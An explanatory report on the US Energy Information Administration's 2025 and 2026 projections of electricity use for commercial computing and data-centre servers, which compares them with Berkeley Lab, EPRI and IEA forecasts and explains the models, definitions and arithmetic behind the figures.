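# The US Energy Information Administration's 2025 projection of electricity use for computing

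## What did the 2025 outlook project for computing?

In its Annual Energy Outlook 2025 (AEO2025), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected that computing would grow from about 8% of commercial-sector electricity use in 2024 to 20% in 2050. EIA is the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, and governments, companies and trade associations use the outlook's long-term projections of the US energy system for planning. The commercial sector consists of businesses and institutions outside manufacturing, other industry and transport, such as offices, shops, hospitals and schools. EIA also includes data centres, which house servers for storing, processing and transmitting data.

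Long-range projections like these matter because the electricity grid is slow to build. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) note in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress, that power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than the data centres that need them. To have capacity ready on time, utilities must start building before the demand appears, and they will have wasted their customers' money if it never does.

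### Projection and forecast

EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (STEO) is a forecast of what the agency expects for the current year and the next. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO) is a projection, in which EIA works out what would follow from a set of assumptions. *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) describes its results as "not predictions of what will happen" but as what could happen under the stated assumptions and methods.

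The Reference case, the main run of the model for AEO2025, assumes that the laws and regulations of December 2024 stay in place through 2050 and that technology improves at past rates. It excludes anything legislatures, agencies or courts did after that month. EIA concedes that some readers may find this unsatisfying because policy changes often, but defends the case as a fixed baseline for measuring the effects of new policies. In the 2026 edition, EIA renamed it the Counterfactual Baseline case and warned readers not to regard it as the most likely case. EIA therefore never offered the 20% figure that people quote from AEO2025 as its best guess.

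A 1977 law requires the head of EIA to prepare a report of this kind every year, but the agency published no edition in 2024 while it overhauled the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), the set of linked models behind the AEO. EIA (2025) released AEO2025 on 15 April 2025. Its press release led with total energy use, which is projected to fall for several years and not rise again until the early 2040s, and did not mention computing. EIA also left out the long market analysis that usually comes with the results, so the computing numbers at first appeared in the tables without commentary.

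The Department of Energy, EIA's parent department, took the unusual step of criticizing the outlook on the day it was released. By law, EIA's data and projections do not need approval from any other federal official. *EIA releases Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (Voegele, 2025) reported that a department spokesperson said the outlook reflected the "disastrous path" of the previous administration. The department also cautioned that the new administration had already reversed many of the policies in the outlook. That caution is fair for power plants and vehicles, which the December 2024 rules directly bind. It matters much less for computing, because those rules did not govern how many servers companies install.

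### The Reference case result

EIA explained the computing result ten weeks later, on 25 June 2025, in a short web article, *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* (2025). Besides giving the two shares, the article compares computing with other end uses, which are the purposes that electricity serves, such as lighting or refrigeration. In the projection, electricity use for commercial computing grows faster than any other end use in buildings, including homes. By the end of the period, computing could use more electricity than any other commercial end use, including lighting, space cooling and ventilation.

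Each generation of computers has used less electricity per unit of work, and in the past these gains held down the growth of computers' total consumption. But EIA expects the amount of computing to grow faster than efficiency improves. Its projection includes no added assumption about a boom in artificial intelligence.

Commercial buildings have been using less electricity per square foot, a ratio that EIA calls electricity intensity. In the Reference case that decline reverses, and EIA names computing as a contributor. Additional data-centre computing also raises the electricity used for cooling and ventilation, because servers give off heat and need more air exchange. Electricity use for cooling and ventilation would still grow without the additional computing, but more slowly.

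### What "computing" includes

EIA's "computing" end use covers data-centre servers, desktop and laptop computers, and monitors in all commercial space. It is broader than data centres because it includes equipment such as a receptionist's laptop, but much narrower in that it excludes the electricity used to cool and ventilate servers. EIA counts that electricity under space cooling and ventilation, along with the air conditioning of shops and schools.

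The omission is large. According to Lawson and colleagues, IT equipment uses roughly half of a data centre's electricity. Cooling typically takes another 40%, and lighting, security systems and losses in power distribution take most of what remains. Only about half of a data centre's electricity could therefore fall under computing in the AEO, with the rest spread across other lines of the same table.

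The 8% for 2024 may also leave out a good part of the servers that most people associate with data centres. *Summary of AEO2025 Buildings Working Group held on November 13, 2024* (Diefenderfer, 2025), an EIA memorandum on preliminary results marked as subject to change, reports that EIA placed the electricity used by existing stand-alone data centres and cryptocurrency mining in a residual category called "Other consumption". EIA also counted uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep servers running through an outage, under miscellaneous loads instead of computing. It is unclear whether the final version kept this treatment. In the June article, EIA lists data-centre servers under computing without qualification, but adds that its projections represent artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency mining and data centres "implicitly", through the total for the sector.

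Press coverage has tended to confuse electricity use for all computing with use by data centres alone. One trade article on the June release reported in its headline that data-centre demand would more than triple by 2050, but the projection also covers office machines. Readers cannot subtract those machines to get a data-centre figure, because EIA did not report data-centre servers separately from other computing until the 2026 edition.

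### From shares to terawatt-hours

A share can rise because computing grows or because everything else shrinks, so the move from 8% to 20% does not by itself give a growth rate. The growth of computing is the growth of its share multiplied by the growth of the total:

computing in 2050 ÷ computing in 2024 = (20% ÷ 8%) × (total in 2050 ÷ total in 2024)

Computing's projected share of commercial electricity use rises from 8% to 20%, a factor of 2.5. If total commercial electricity use stays flat, computing's use also grows 2.5-fold over 26 years, or about 3.6% a year. If the total grows by 30%, computing's use grows 3.25-fold (2.5 × 1.3), or about 4.6% a year. Because the shares are rounded, the factor of 2.5 could be as low as 2.3 (from 8.5% to 19.5%) or as high as 2.7 (from 7.5% to 20.5%).

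The text of the June article gives no absolute amounts for computing, but they can be estimated roughly from its chart. Wiseman (2025), in *EIA*, an article for the market-research firm Industrial Info Resources, put computing at about 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and just under 350 TWh in 2050. A terawatt-hour is one billion kilowatt-hours, which EIA writes as BkWh. On the same reading, computing starts as the smallest use in the chart, just below refrigeration. It passes refrigeration by the end of 2025, space cooling around 2040 and ventilation by 2050. Ventilation, the largest of these uses in 2024, rises from around 210 TWh to just over 300 TWh. Wiseman mistakenly calls the category "industrial computing", although the chart covers the commercial sector.

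The starting value of 100 TWh is probably somewhat low. Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025) reports an EIA forecast of 1,486 TWh for commercial electricity sales in 2025, with total US consumption rising about 2% from 4,110 TWh in 2024. If commercial sales rose at the same rate, they were about 1,455 TWh in 2024, and 8% of that is about 115 TWh. Even 7.5%, the smallest share that rounds to 8%, would be 109 TWh.

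An end value of 350 TWh fits the published share better. If 350 TWh is 20% of the total in 2050, the total is about 1,750 TWh, about 20% more than in 2024. That falls between the two worked examples above and implies that electricity use for computing triples, growing by about 4.4% a year. If it starts from 100 TWh instead, it grows 3.5-fold, or 4.9% a year.

Every value in the table below is an estimate. The values for the intermediate years are calculated from a constant growth rate, not read from the chart, and EIA's own projection may be less smooth.

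| Year | Computing, starting from the chart reading (TWh) | Computing, starting from the 8% share (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 115 |
| 2025 | 105 | 120 |
| 2026 | 110 | 125 |
| 2030 | 135 | 150 |
| 2040 | 215 | 230 |
| 2050 | 350 | 350 |

These amounts are modest compared with total US electricity use. Computing, as EIA defines it, used somewhere between 2.4% and 2.8% of the country's electricity in 2024. That is well below its 8% share of commercial electricity because the commercial sector uses only a little over a third of the US total.

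### The eleven cases

EIA ran its model eleven times for AEO2025, changing one group of assumptions at a time, and presents the runs together as a range of outcomes for the energy system rather than relying on the Reference case alone. The case descriptions that accompany EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explain how the runs differ.

| Case | What EIA changed |
|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing; GDP grows 1.8% a year |
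| High and Low Economic Growth | GDP grows 2.1% or 1.2% a year, with population and productivity to match |
| High and Low Oil Price | Brent crude costs about $155 or $47 a barrel in 2050, against roughly $91 in the Reference case |
| High and Low Oil and Gas Supply | New wells yield 50% more or 50% less, and drilling technology improves faster or more slowly |
| High and Low Zero-Carbon Technology Cost | Capital costs of solar, wind, nuclear and similar plants stay at their 2025 level, or fall 40% below the Reference case by 2050 |
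| Alternative Electricity | The April 2024 federal carbon rules for power plants are not in place |
| Alternative Transportation | Recent vehicle efficiency and emission rules are not in place, and manufacturers and charging networks respond more slowly |

None of the cases directly varies data-centre demand. EIA ran no case in which companies build twice or half as many data centres, or in which chips improve faster or more slowly than in the past. Most of the cases concern the supply of energy or the fuel that vehicles burn. Cheaper gas or solar panels might affect computing indirectly, through the price of electricity, but those cases don't show how much computing people will want.

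The two economic growth cases come closest. A richer economy would presumably have more commercial floorspace, and EIA bases many of its assumptions on average energy use per unit of floorspace. But the effect is small. Over 26 years, annual growth of 2.1% instead of 1.8% makes the economy of 2050 about 8% larger than in the Reference case, and growth of 1.2% makes it about 14% smaller. If electricity use for computing changed in proportion to GDP, which is not how EIA models it, the 350 TWh would become roughly 380 TWh in the high-growth case and 300 TWh in the low-growth case.

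If electricity use for computing grew 6.4% a year instead of 4.4%, it would reach about 570 TWh in 2050, over 60% more than in the Reference case. An error of two percentage points would not be unusually large for an industry that replaces its equipment every few years.

The spread of computing electricity use across the eleven cases is a poor measure of the projection's uncertainty, because the assumptions most likely to make the 20% figure wrong are the same in every case. The cases show only how computing responds to oil prices, economic growth and power-plant rules. If they gave similar results for computing, that would reflect which assumptions EIA varied and would not show that the projection is robust. EIA included a High Electricity Demand case in its 2026 edition, but the 2025 edition had no equivalent.

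## How did EIA's model reach this figure, and how has it changed between editions?

EIA calculated the 2025 figure in the Commercial Demand Module, the part of NEMS that covers the commercial sector. The module starts from floor area rather than a list of planned data centres or a forecast of chip sales. EIA's *Commercial Demand Module* (2022) and *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) describe the same order of calculation for the 2022 and 2026 editions, so AEO2025 almost certainly followed it too.

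### From floorspace to electricity use

EIA sorts commercial buildings into 11 types, such as large offices, health care, warehouses and "other", and divides the country into nine regions. It takes the starting floorspace for each of the 99 combinations from the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), which it conducts every four to six years. AEO2025 uses the 2018 survey, which estimated the national total at 96.5 billion square feet. For each later year, the module retires some old buildings and adds enough new ones for total floorspace to grow at a rate taken from a separate economic model.

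The module then multiplies floorspace by the amount of each energy service that a square foot needs. A service is the useful result, such as cooling or computing, before allowing for how efficiently the equipment delivers it. For each building type and region, the calculation is roughly:

electricity use = floorspace × service needed per square foot ÷ equipment efficiency

For seven major uses, including cooling, ventilation and lighting, the module simulates which equipment owners buy. They favor equipment that costs less over its lifetime, but EIA assumes that most are reluctant to switch technologies. In large offices, for example, it assumes that owners of 62% of the floorspace replace worn-out heating equipment with the same technology. EIA models minor uses, including computing, in less detail, so computing's growth depends mainly on the service levels and efficiencies that EIA enters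 directly.

In the 2026 documentation, EIA assumes that a 10% rise in electricity prices cuts electricity use for computing by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for most major uses. EIA also assumes that people use more heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting when efficient equipment makes them cheaper to run, but it includes no such rebound effect for computing. This omission is questionable because cheaper computing has usually led people to do more of it.

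EIA benchmarks the results to its own totals for the whole commercial sector. The totals for past years come from its State Energy Data System and *Monthly Energy Review*, and those for the near future come from its *Short-Term Energy Outlook*.

Floorspace explains only a small part of the projected growth in electricity use for computing. In the main report of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), commercial floorspace grows by 0.8% to 1.2% a year, which would add 23% to 36% between 2024 and 2050. Since electricity use for computing roughly triples in AEO2025, the amount used per square foot would have to reach 2.2 to 2.5 times its 2024 level. Most of the growth therefore comes from EIA's assumptions about how much companies will use computers in their buildings.

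### Data-centre rooms in ordinary buildings

EIA changed those assumptions for AEO2025. In earlier editions, it had placed data centres in large office buildings. Diefenderfer, describing preliminary work, reports that EIA used detailed CBECS responses to put data-centre rooms in 8 of the 11 building types. Hospitals and many universities, for example, have such rooms. In the 2018 survey, they were most common in health care buildings and large offices.

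Within each of these building types, EIA treated some of the floorspace as data-centre space, which needs more computing, cooling and ventilation than the rest. It then raised both that share and the energy needed per square foot over time, but did not make the number of buildings grow faster. According to EIA's June 2025 article, as much as 7% of all commercial floorspace needs additional energy to meet data-centre demand by 2050.

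Data centres can noticeably raise average cooling needs even if they occupy a small share of floorspace. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), an article on the 2026 edition, reports that data-centre space needs up to 2.9 times as much energy for cooling per square foot as other space. If 7% of floorspace needed 2.9 times as much, the average would be 13% higher than with no data centres (0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.9 = 1.13).

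The 7% is nevertheless far too large an area to consist of densely packed server halls. If commercial floorspace grows 1% a year from its 2018 level, 7% of it in 2050 is about 9 billion square feet. Even if all 350 TWh of computing took place there, it would use only about 38 kilowatt-hours per square foot, about two and a half times the 14.9 that the average commercial building used for all purposes in 2003, the record year. EIA's projection therefore seems to involve growth in server rooms more than in giant data-centre campuses.

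### Standalone data centres and artificial intelligence

The largest technology companies run much of their computing in standalone data centres, buildings used only to house servers. EIA did not model these explicitly for AEO2025. Diefenderfer records that when a participant in EIA's working group asked about industrial-scale data centres, EIA replied that it lacked the data to model standalone ones reliably.

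Some standalone centres did enter the calculation. EIA's *Residential and Commercial Buildings AEO2025 Working Group Meeting II* (2024), a set of preliminary slides, explains that any standalone centres captured by CBECS went into the "other" building type. Electricity used by servers in these buildings can count as computing, unlike electricity in the residual category "Other consumption". The June article reports that much of the growth in data centres takes place in offices and "other" buildings, including standalone centres. The final projection therefore allowed for some growth in standalone centres, but did not separately estimate how many of them companies would build or how much power each would use.

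EIA added no assumptions about a boom in artificial intelligence (AI) or about efforts to reduce the energy use of data centres or AI. In principle, these omissions could make the projection too low or too high. But leaving out an AI boom is an awkward choice for a projection to 2050, because AI servers draw more power than conventional ones. A shift towards them would raise electricity use even if the total number of servers stayed the same.

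EIA replies that its benchmarks cover all electricity use in the commercial sector, so the sector total includes any electricity an AI data centre used in 2024, whether or not the model has a category for it. This is a good answer for the projection's starting point.

Benchmarking does not determine how fast AI demand will grow. The benchmarks consist of past data and a forecast that, in April 2025, extended only to the end of 2026. For the other 24 years, growth depends on the model's assumptions, and electricity counted in a general residual grows at the rate EIA gives the residual. For example, if the residual included 30 TWh of AI demand in 2024, that demand would reach 39 TWh in 2050 at 1% a year and almost 360 TWh at 10%, even though both paths match the same 2024 benchmark.

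EIA treated the residual as changing over time, and told the working group that these unassigned loads include equipment people would expect to increase with computing. That makes the projection less likely to miss AI growth altogether, but it is a weak substitute for modelling servers directly.

### The change from the 2023 edition

AEO2025 starts with less electricity use for computing than AEO2023 but projects faster growth through 2050. Diefenderfer attributes the lower start to recent efficiency gains and the faster growth largely to expanding data centres. Part of the difference also comes from a change of survey. AEO2023 used the 2012 CBECS, which put commercial floorspace at 87.1 billion square feet, about 10% less than the 2018 survey used for AEO2025. AEO2025 therefore starts with more floorspace, despite its lower electricity use for computing.

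The consulting firm Synapse Energy found in *AEO 2025 highlights the importance of federal-level electricity policies* (2025) that the projected growth in total electricity sales from 2024 to 2050 was 117% larger in AEO2025 than in AEO2023. For example, if AEO2023 had projected growth of 1,000 TWh, AEO2025 would project growth of 2,170 TWh. Synapse noted that EIA had not changed its demand projection this much in the previous several editions.

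The 117% reflects demand from electric vehicles as well as data centres, so it does not measure AI's electricity demand alone. Synapse thought data centres and electrification, particularly electric vehicles, were the likely causes, but did not estimate how much each contributed. AEO2025 projects more electric vehicles on the road than AEO2023 because it includes federal tailpipe rules for model years 2027 to 2032 and California's sales mandates for zero-emission vehicles, neither of which was in the earlier edition.

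EIA also changed how it classifies electricity for vehicle charging. AEO2023 counted it under transport, but AEO2025 assigns it to the residential or commercial sector, depending on where drivers plug in. The change does not affect national sales, but it adds charging to the commercial sector's growth, so comparing commercial sales in the two editions exaggerates the growth from buildings.

The change could also slightly affect computing's 20% share. If the commercial total of about 1,750 TWh in 2050 included 150 TWh of vehicle charging, computing's 350 TWh would be 20% of the total with charging and 22% without it. The June article does not specify whether its total includes charging.

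### Servers in the 2026 edition

AEO2026, released on 8 April 2026, was the first edition to report data-centre servers as a separate end use. EIA estimated the change in their electricity use from the number of installed servers and the power they draw, using data from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research laboratory. EIA still used the 2018 CBECS to distribute data-centre rooms among regions and building types, and represented standalone centres only implicitly, within "other" buildings.

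EIA made AI an explicit part of the projection in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). Earlier, it had added no assumption about AI, even in its baseline. According to the case descriptions, EIA now assumes in every case that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. It also assumes that the power drawn by AI servers grows exponentially until 2040, and that companies increasingly buy servers with more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

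EIA added a High Electricity Demand case, which varies data-centre demand directly, and a case that combines the two policy cases. It also dropped the two oil-price cases, so the total is still eleven.

| In 2050 | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Installed servers of all types | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers as a share of all servers | about 30% | more than 60% |
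| Growth in number of AI servers after 2040 | Linear | Exponential |
| Efficiency after 2040 | Average power draw falls 10% every three years, beyond past trends | Past trends only |
| Servers' annual energy consumption compared with 2018 | 8.5 times | 15.7 times |
| Server electricity use | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |
| Servers' share of electricity use in commercial buildings | 22% | 33% |

Nearly all the additional servers in the High Electricity Demand case are AI servers. The percentages imply about 18 million AI servers in the baseline and 68 million in the high case, compared with 42 million and 45 million conventional servers, respectively.

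The baseline also depends on an efficiency assumption. A 10% reduction in power draw every three years compounds to about 30% over a decade. Without it, servers would draw about 1.4 times as much power in 2050, which matches EIA's assumption that AI servers draw 40% more power in the high case than in the baseline. Efficiency may start to improve faster in 2040, 14 years after publication, but EIA gives no particular reason why it should.

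The main differences between the cases begin around 2040, so the gap between 446 and 818 TWh is a poor guide to uncertainty in the early 2030s, the years that matter more to utilities deciding what to build now. EIA also did not run a matching low case, in which companies buy fewer AI servers than expected or chips improve unusually fast.

EIA estimates that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or about 104 TWh based on the agency's forecast of 1,486 TWh in commercial sales that year. Server use would have to grow 6.0% a year from that level to reach 446 TWh by 2050, and 8.6% a year to reach the high case's 818 TWh. In the high case, servers in "other" buildings, the category that contains standalone data centres, use 581 TWh, or 71% of the server total. In 2025, a year before this projection, EIA had too little data to model these buildings.

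These totals exclude cooling. In the high case, cooling uses 84 TWh more than in the baseline, mostly because data centres run more intensively. EIA also assumes that cooling, ventilation and other support for servers can be up to three times more intensive than in the baseline.

According to EIA, total US electricity consumption grows 1.6% a year in the High Electricity Demand case, slightly more than the 1.5% in the High Economic Growth case. Additional data-centre demand therefore raises national consumption about as much as faster growth of the entire economy does. Across most cases, servers and electric vehicles together account for 50% to 80% of the growth in electricity demand by 2050, but 10% to 25% of total demand in that year.

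The 2026 case descriptions list annual server consumption of 800 TWh in the baseline and 1,440 TWh in the high case, but the published results are 446 and 818 TWh. EIA does not explain the difference. It may have used the larger numbers only to calculate growth, then applied that growth to a lower starting value. The arithmetic fits this explanation. Dividing the published results by the growth factors of 8.5 and 15.7 gives about 52 TWh for 2018 in both cases, while dividing the larger numbers gives more than 90 TWh. If EIA did this, the starting value affects the result almost as much as the choice of case.

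### Why EIA renamed the Reference case

EIA renamed its Reference case the Counterfactual Baseline because people often mistook it for the agency's "preferred, safest, or most likely case". It constructed the case the same way as in previous years, with the laws in force updated to December 2025.

The new name is clumsy, but it is an improvement on "Reference case", particularly for data centres. Under the old name, a reader might reasonably have taken 446 TWh as EIA's central forecast and 818 TWh as an outlier, although EIA assigns no probability to either.

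### Comparing computing in 2025 with servers in 2026

AEO2025 projects 350 TWh in 2050 for servers and office computers together, while AEO2026 projects 446 TWh for servers alone. The 27% difference therefore does not show how much EIA raised its projection. Adding office computers to the 2026 figure would still not make the two fully comparable, because AEO2026 combines them with copiers, scanners and other office equipment, which EIA had kept separate from computing in the 2022 documentation.

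If the categories were otherwise the same, the real increase would be more than 27%, because servers are only part of computing. However, AEO2025 may have counted many standalone data centres under "Other consumption", in which case some of the apparent increase could be electricity that EIA had already counted there. The starting shares give some reason to suspect this. All computing made up 8% of commercial electricity use in 2024, and servers alone made up 7% in 2025, which leaves only about one percentage point, or perhaps two with rounding, for all office computers and monitors.

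The shares for 2050 are also hard to compare. The increase from 20% to 22% understates the revision, because the 22% excludes office computers and applies to a larger total. If 446 TWh is 22% of electricity use in commercial buildings, the total is about 2,030 TWh, compared with about 1,750 TWh for the commercial sector in AEO2025.

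## How does the projection compare with Berkeley Lab and industry forecasts?

Forecasters outside EIA expect data centres to use far more electricity than EIA projects for computing, and much sooner. LBNL's central forecast is 649 TWh in 2030, while computing in AEO2025 reaches only about 350 TWh by 2050. Roughly half of the gap in any given year exists because LBNL counts all the electricity a data centre uses, including for cooling, while EIA counts only what the computers use.

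### From equipment to electricity

LBNL estimates how many machines data centres contain and how much power each one draws. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe this method in a study that Congress requested. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, apply it to newer data and extend the forecast from 2028 to 2030. The calculation has five steps:

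1. LBNL obtains past and expected shipments of servers and AI chips from market analysts. In the 2026 update, US data centres receive about 1.5 million servers with AI chips in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.
2. It adds up the shipments still in service to get the installed stock. Assuming that servers with AI chips last five years on average, it arrives at nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, alongside 29.6 million conventional ones.
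3. It estimates the average power that each type of server draws over a year.
4. It multiplies the stock by the power draw, then adds storage devices and network equipment.
5. It multiplies the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its IT equipment alone. This step adds cooling and losses in power distribution. LBNL puts the national average at 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030.

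The third step needs the most guesswork, because servers almost never draw the maximum power on their specification sheets. LBNL averages the power a server draws when working and when idle:

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization is a server's average workload as a share of its maximum. Suppose a server rated at 10 kilowatts draws 8 when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilization it averages 3.2 kilowatts (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8), less than a third of its rating.

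### LBNL's forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In the 2024 study, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. They expected 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0%, and gave no central value. They got the low end by setting chip shipments, server workloads and cooling needs all to their lowest plausible values, and the high end by setting them all to their highest plausible values.

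Smith and colleagues give a central forecast of 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. They also varied a few assumptions one at a time to see how much each one matters.

| Change from the central assumptions | Data-centre electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
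| 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 | −11% |
| AI chips last four years, not five | 590 | −9% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as those Google designs for its own use | 664 | +2% |
| AI servers draw more power when idle and do more work | 782 | +21% |

The last change has the largest effect. In the central forecast, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and servers used for inference (running finished AI models for users) reach 20% utilization by 2030. Raising both to 30% adds 133 TWh with no additional servers. The server in the example above would then average 4.5 kilowatts, about 40% more.

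The evidence for both assumptions is thin. The 20% idle figure comes from laboratory measurements, and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed it. Other industry experts told LBNL that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. LBNL had assumed 40% utilization in 2024 and lowered it on experts' advice, but it had almost no measurements to check either number against. The largest uncertainty in its forecast is therefore how companies run their servers, which is harder to observe than how many they buy.

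Utilities would need to plan for about the same capacity in either case, because the equipment is the same. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres would need 148 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections in 2030, if they draw half of their reserved power on average.

### Forecasts from construction plans and from the IEA

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, counts data centres instead of chips. It starts with those that are operating, under construction or planned, then assumes that only some of the planned ones will be running by 2030. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning, while the high scenario includes all of both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

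EPRI has sharply raised its projection for 2030, to between 380 and 790 TWh, or 9% to 17% of US electricity. The higher-growth scenario in its 2024 study reached 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central, which is close to the bottom of the new range.

In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's summary of the new study, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues note that their range roughly agrees with LBNL's 2024 range through 2028. That agreement is some reassurance, since one group counted chips and the other counted building projects. But the same few technology companies order most of the chips and plan the largest buildings, so if they are too optimistic, both forecasts will be too high.

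The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, is more cautious. According to Smith and colleagues, it projected in 2025 that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. The IEA used a method much like LBNL's, and Smith and colleagues cite the gap between the two projections as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to expected chip shipments. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's 2026 update, projects worldwide use of 950 TWh in 2030, close to the earlier projection. If LBNL's 649 TWh were also right, the United States would account for more than two-thirds of the world total, leaving about 300 TWh for all other countries combined.

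In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how the organization built its estimate.

| Source | Published | Target year | TWh | Cooling | Storage and networks | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, AEO2025, computing | April 2025 | 2050 | About 350 | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| EIA, AEO2026, servers | April 2026 | 2050 | 446 (baseline) to 818 | No | Probably not | Probably not |
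| Shehabi and colleagues (LBNL) | December 2024 | 2028 | 325–580 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith and colleagues (LBNL) | June 2026 | 2030 | 649 (521–843) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 2030 | 380–790 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEA, US only, as cited by Smith and colleagues | April 2025 | 2030 | About 430 | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| IEA, worldwide | 2026 | 2030 | 950 | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

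The percentages in these forecasts are even harder to compare than the amounts, because they are shares of different totals. LBNL's 11.8% is a share of about 5,500 TWh, a total based on forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. That total implies that electricity use outside data centres will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. By contrast, IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that all US electricity use will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years, to roughly 4,600 TWh. LBNL's 649 TWh would be about 14% of that total.

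In LBNL's central forecast, data centres add about 415 TWh of demand between 2025 and 2030, nearly as much as the IEA expects total US demand to grow. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* reports that data centres account for almost half of US growth in the IEA's 2025 projection. Either total demand will grow much faster than the IEA expects, or LBNL's central forecast is too high.

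### How much do definitions explain?

The range in LBNL's 2024 report implies that data center electricity use grows by 13% to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028. In AEO2025, electricity use for computing grows by 4.4% to 4.9% a year, depending on the starting value. Different definitions explain very little of this gap. AEO2025 includes office computers, whose electricity use presumably grows more slowly than that of servers. But even if office computers made up a quarter of the electricity used for computing in 2024 and their use did not grow, the rest would grow by only about 5.2% a year.

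The periods also differ. A five-year boom could in principle fit within a slow 26-year average, but it would have to end abruptly. If electricity use for computing started at 115 TWh in 2024 and grew by 13% a year, the bottom of LBNL's range, it would reach AEO2025's value for 2050 around 2033 and then have to stay flat for 17 years.

LBNL's breakdown of its 2030 forecast allows a closer comparison of the amounts. AI servers use 55% of the total and 84% of all server electricity, so servers of every kind use about 425 TWh. Cooling and power losses use roughly 170 TWh, and storage and networks roughly 50 TWh. LBNL's PUE for 2030 implies that IT equipment uses nearly three-quarters of a data centre's electricity, so cooling takes a smaller share than under the usual rule of thumb. Lawson and colleagues put IT equipment at about half.

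LBNL projects 649 TWh for 2030, about 200 TWh more than the 446 TWh that EIA's 2026 baseline projects for servers in 2050. LBNL's total is higher only because it includes more than servers. For servers alone, LBNL projects 425 TWh, slightly less than EIA. This difference in definitions doesn't explain why LBNL expects servers to reach roughly that level 20 years earlier.

The EIA and LBNL projections still differ widely when compared for the same year. If server electricity use in EIA's 2026 baseline grows at a constant rate, it would reach about 140 TWh in 2030, some 510 TWh less than LBNL's total. Cooling, storage and networks explain about 225 TWh (44%) of that gap. Server use in EIA's baseline may grow faster than average in the early years, but even at 10% a year it would be less than 170 TWh in 2030.

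The comparison with AEO2025 gives a similar result. Growing at a constant rate, computing would use about 120 to 135 TWh in 2028, compared with LBNL's range of 325 to 580 TWh. If servers account for the same share of LBNL's total as in 2030, they would use about 210 to 380 TWh. The difference in definitions would then explain a little over half of the gap at the low end of LBNL's range and a little under half at the high end. Removing office computers from EIA's figure would widen the remaining gap.

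LBNL also projects faster growth in the number of AI servers, a comparison that doesn't involve cooling. It expects nearly 19 million in 2030, while EIA's 2026 baseline has about 18 million in 2050, even though EIA took its server data from LBNL's 2024 study. Part of the difference may arise because LBNL counts a new rack with 72 GPUs as 18 servers with four GPUs each. Many older servers hold eight, so the same number of chips can now make up twice as many servers.

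The EPRI and LBNL forecasts are harder to compare because EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining and LBNL estimates it separately. Shehabi and colleagues cite an EIA estimate that mining used about 70 TWh in 2023, based on 10.3 GW of known capacity running 80% of the time. If mining stayed at that level, it could matter when comparing two central forecasts, but it is small compared with the 410 TWh difference between EPRI's low and high scenarios.

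### Speculative projects and missed booms

Forecasts based on requests for power are the easiest to inflate. A developer may approach several utilities while still choosing a site, and if each utility adds the request to its forecast, one data centre counts several times. Shehabi and colleagues cite Microsoft's complaint that the utility Georgia Power was overestimating demand from projects that had not yet chosen it as their supplier. They add that utilities have consistently overestimated average and peak demand.

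Even a real project may use much less power than its developer requests. The IEA notes that data centres often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first and add servers gradually. EPRI warns against treating announced capacity in the pipeline as a prediction of peak demand. Some projects are also dropped. EPRI thought one project reported by S&P Global, known as Stargate and expected to reach 5 GW by 2030, might have been cancelled. At a constant 5 GW, it would use about 44 TWh a year, more than a tenth of EPRI's low scenario for the whole country.

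EPRI discounts planned projects to account for this, but its discounts are judgements. Much of the range in its forecast comes from whether it assumes companies will finish 25% or 100% of the projects in advanced planning.

LBNL's method avoids double counting, because a manufacturer ships each chip only once. But it can still overestimate growth during a boom. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so most of the shipments behind the 2030 figure are analysts' expectations. Smith and colleagues report that analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half since the 2024 study. The cut is less dramatic than it sounds, since the analysts also expect more powerful chips and higher revenue. Still, testing a 15% reduction in shipments seems mild after revisions of that size.

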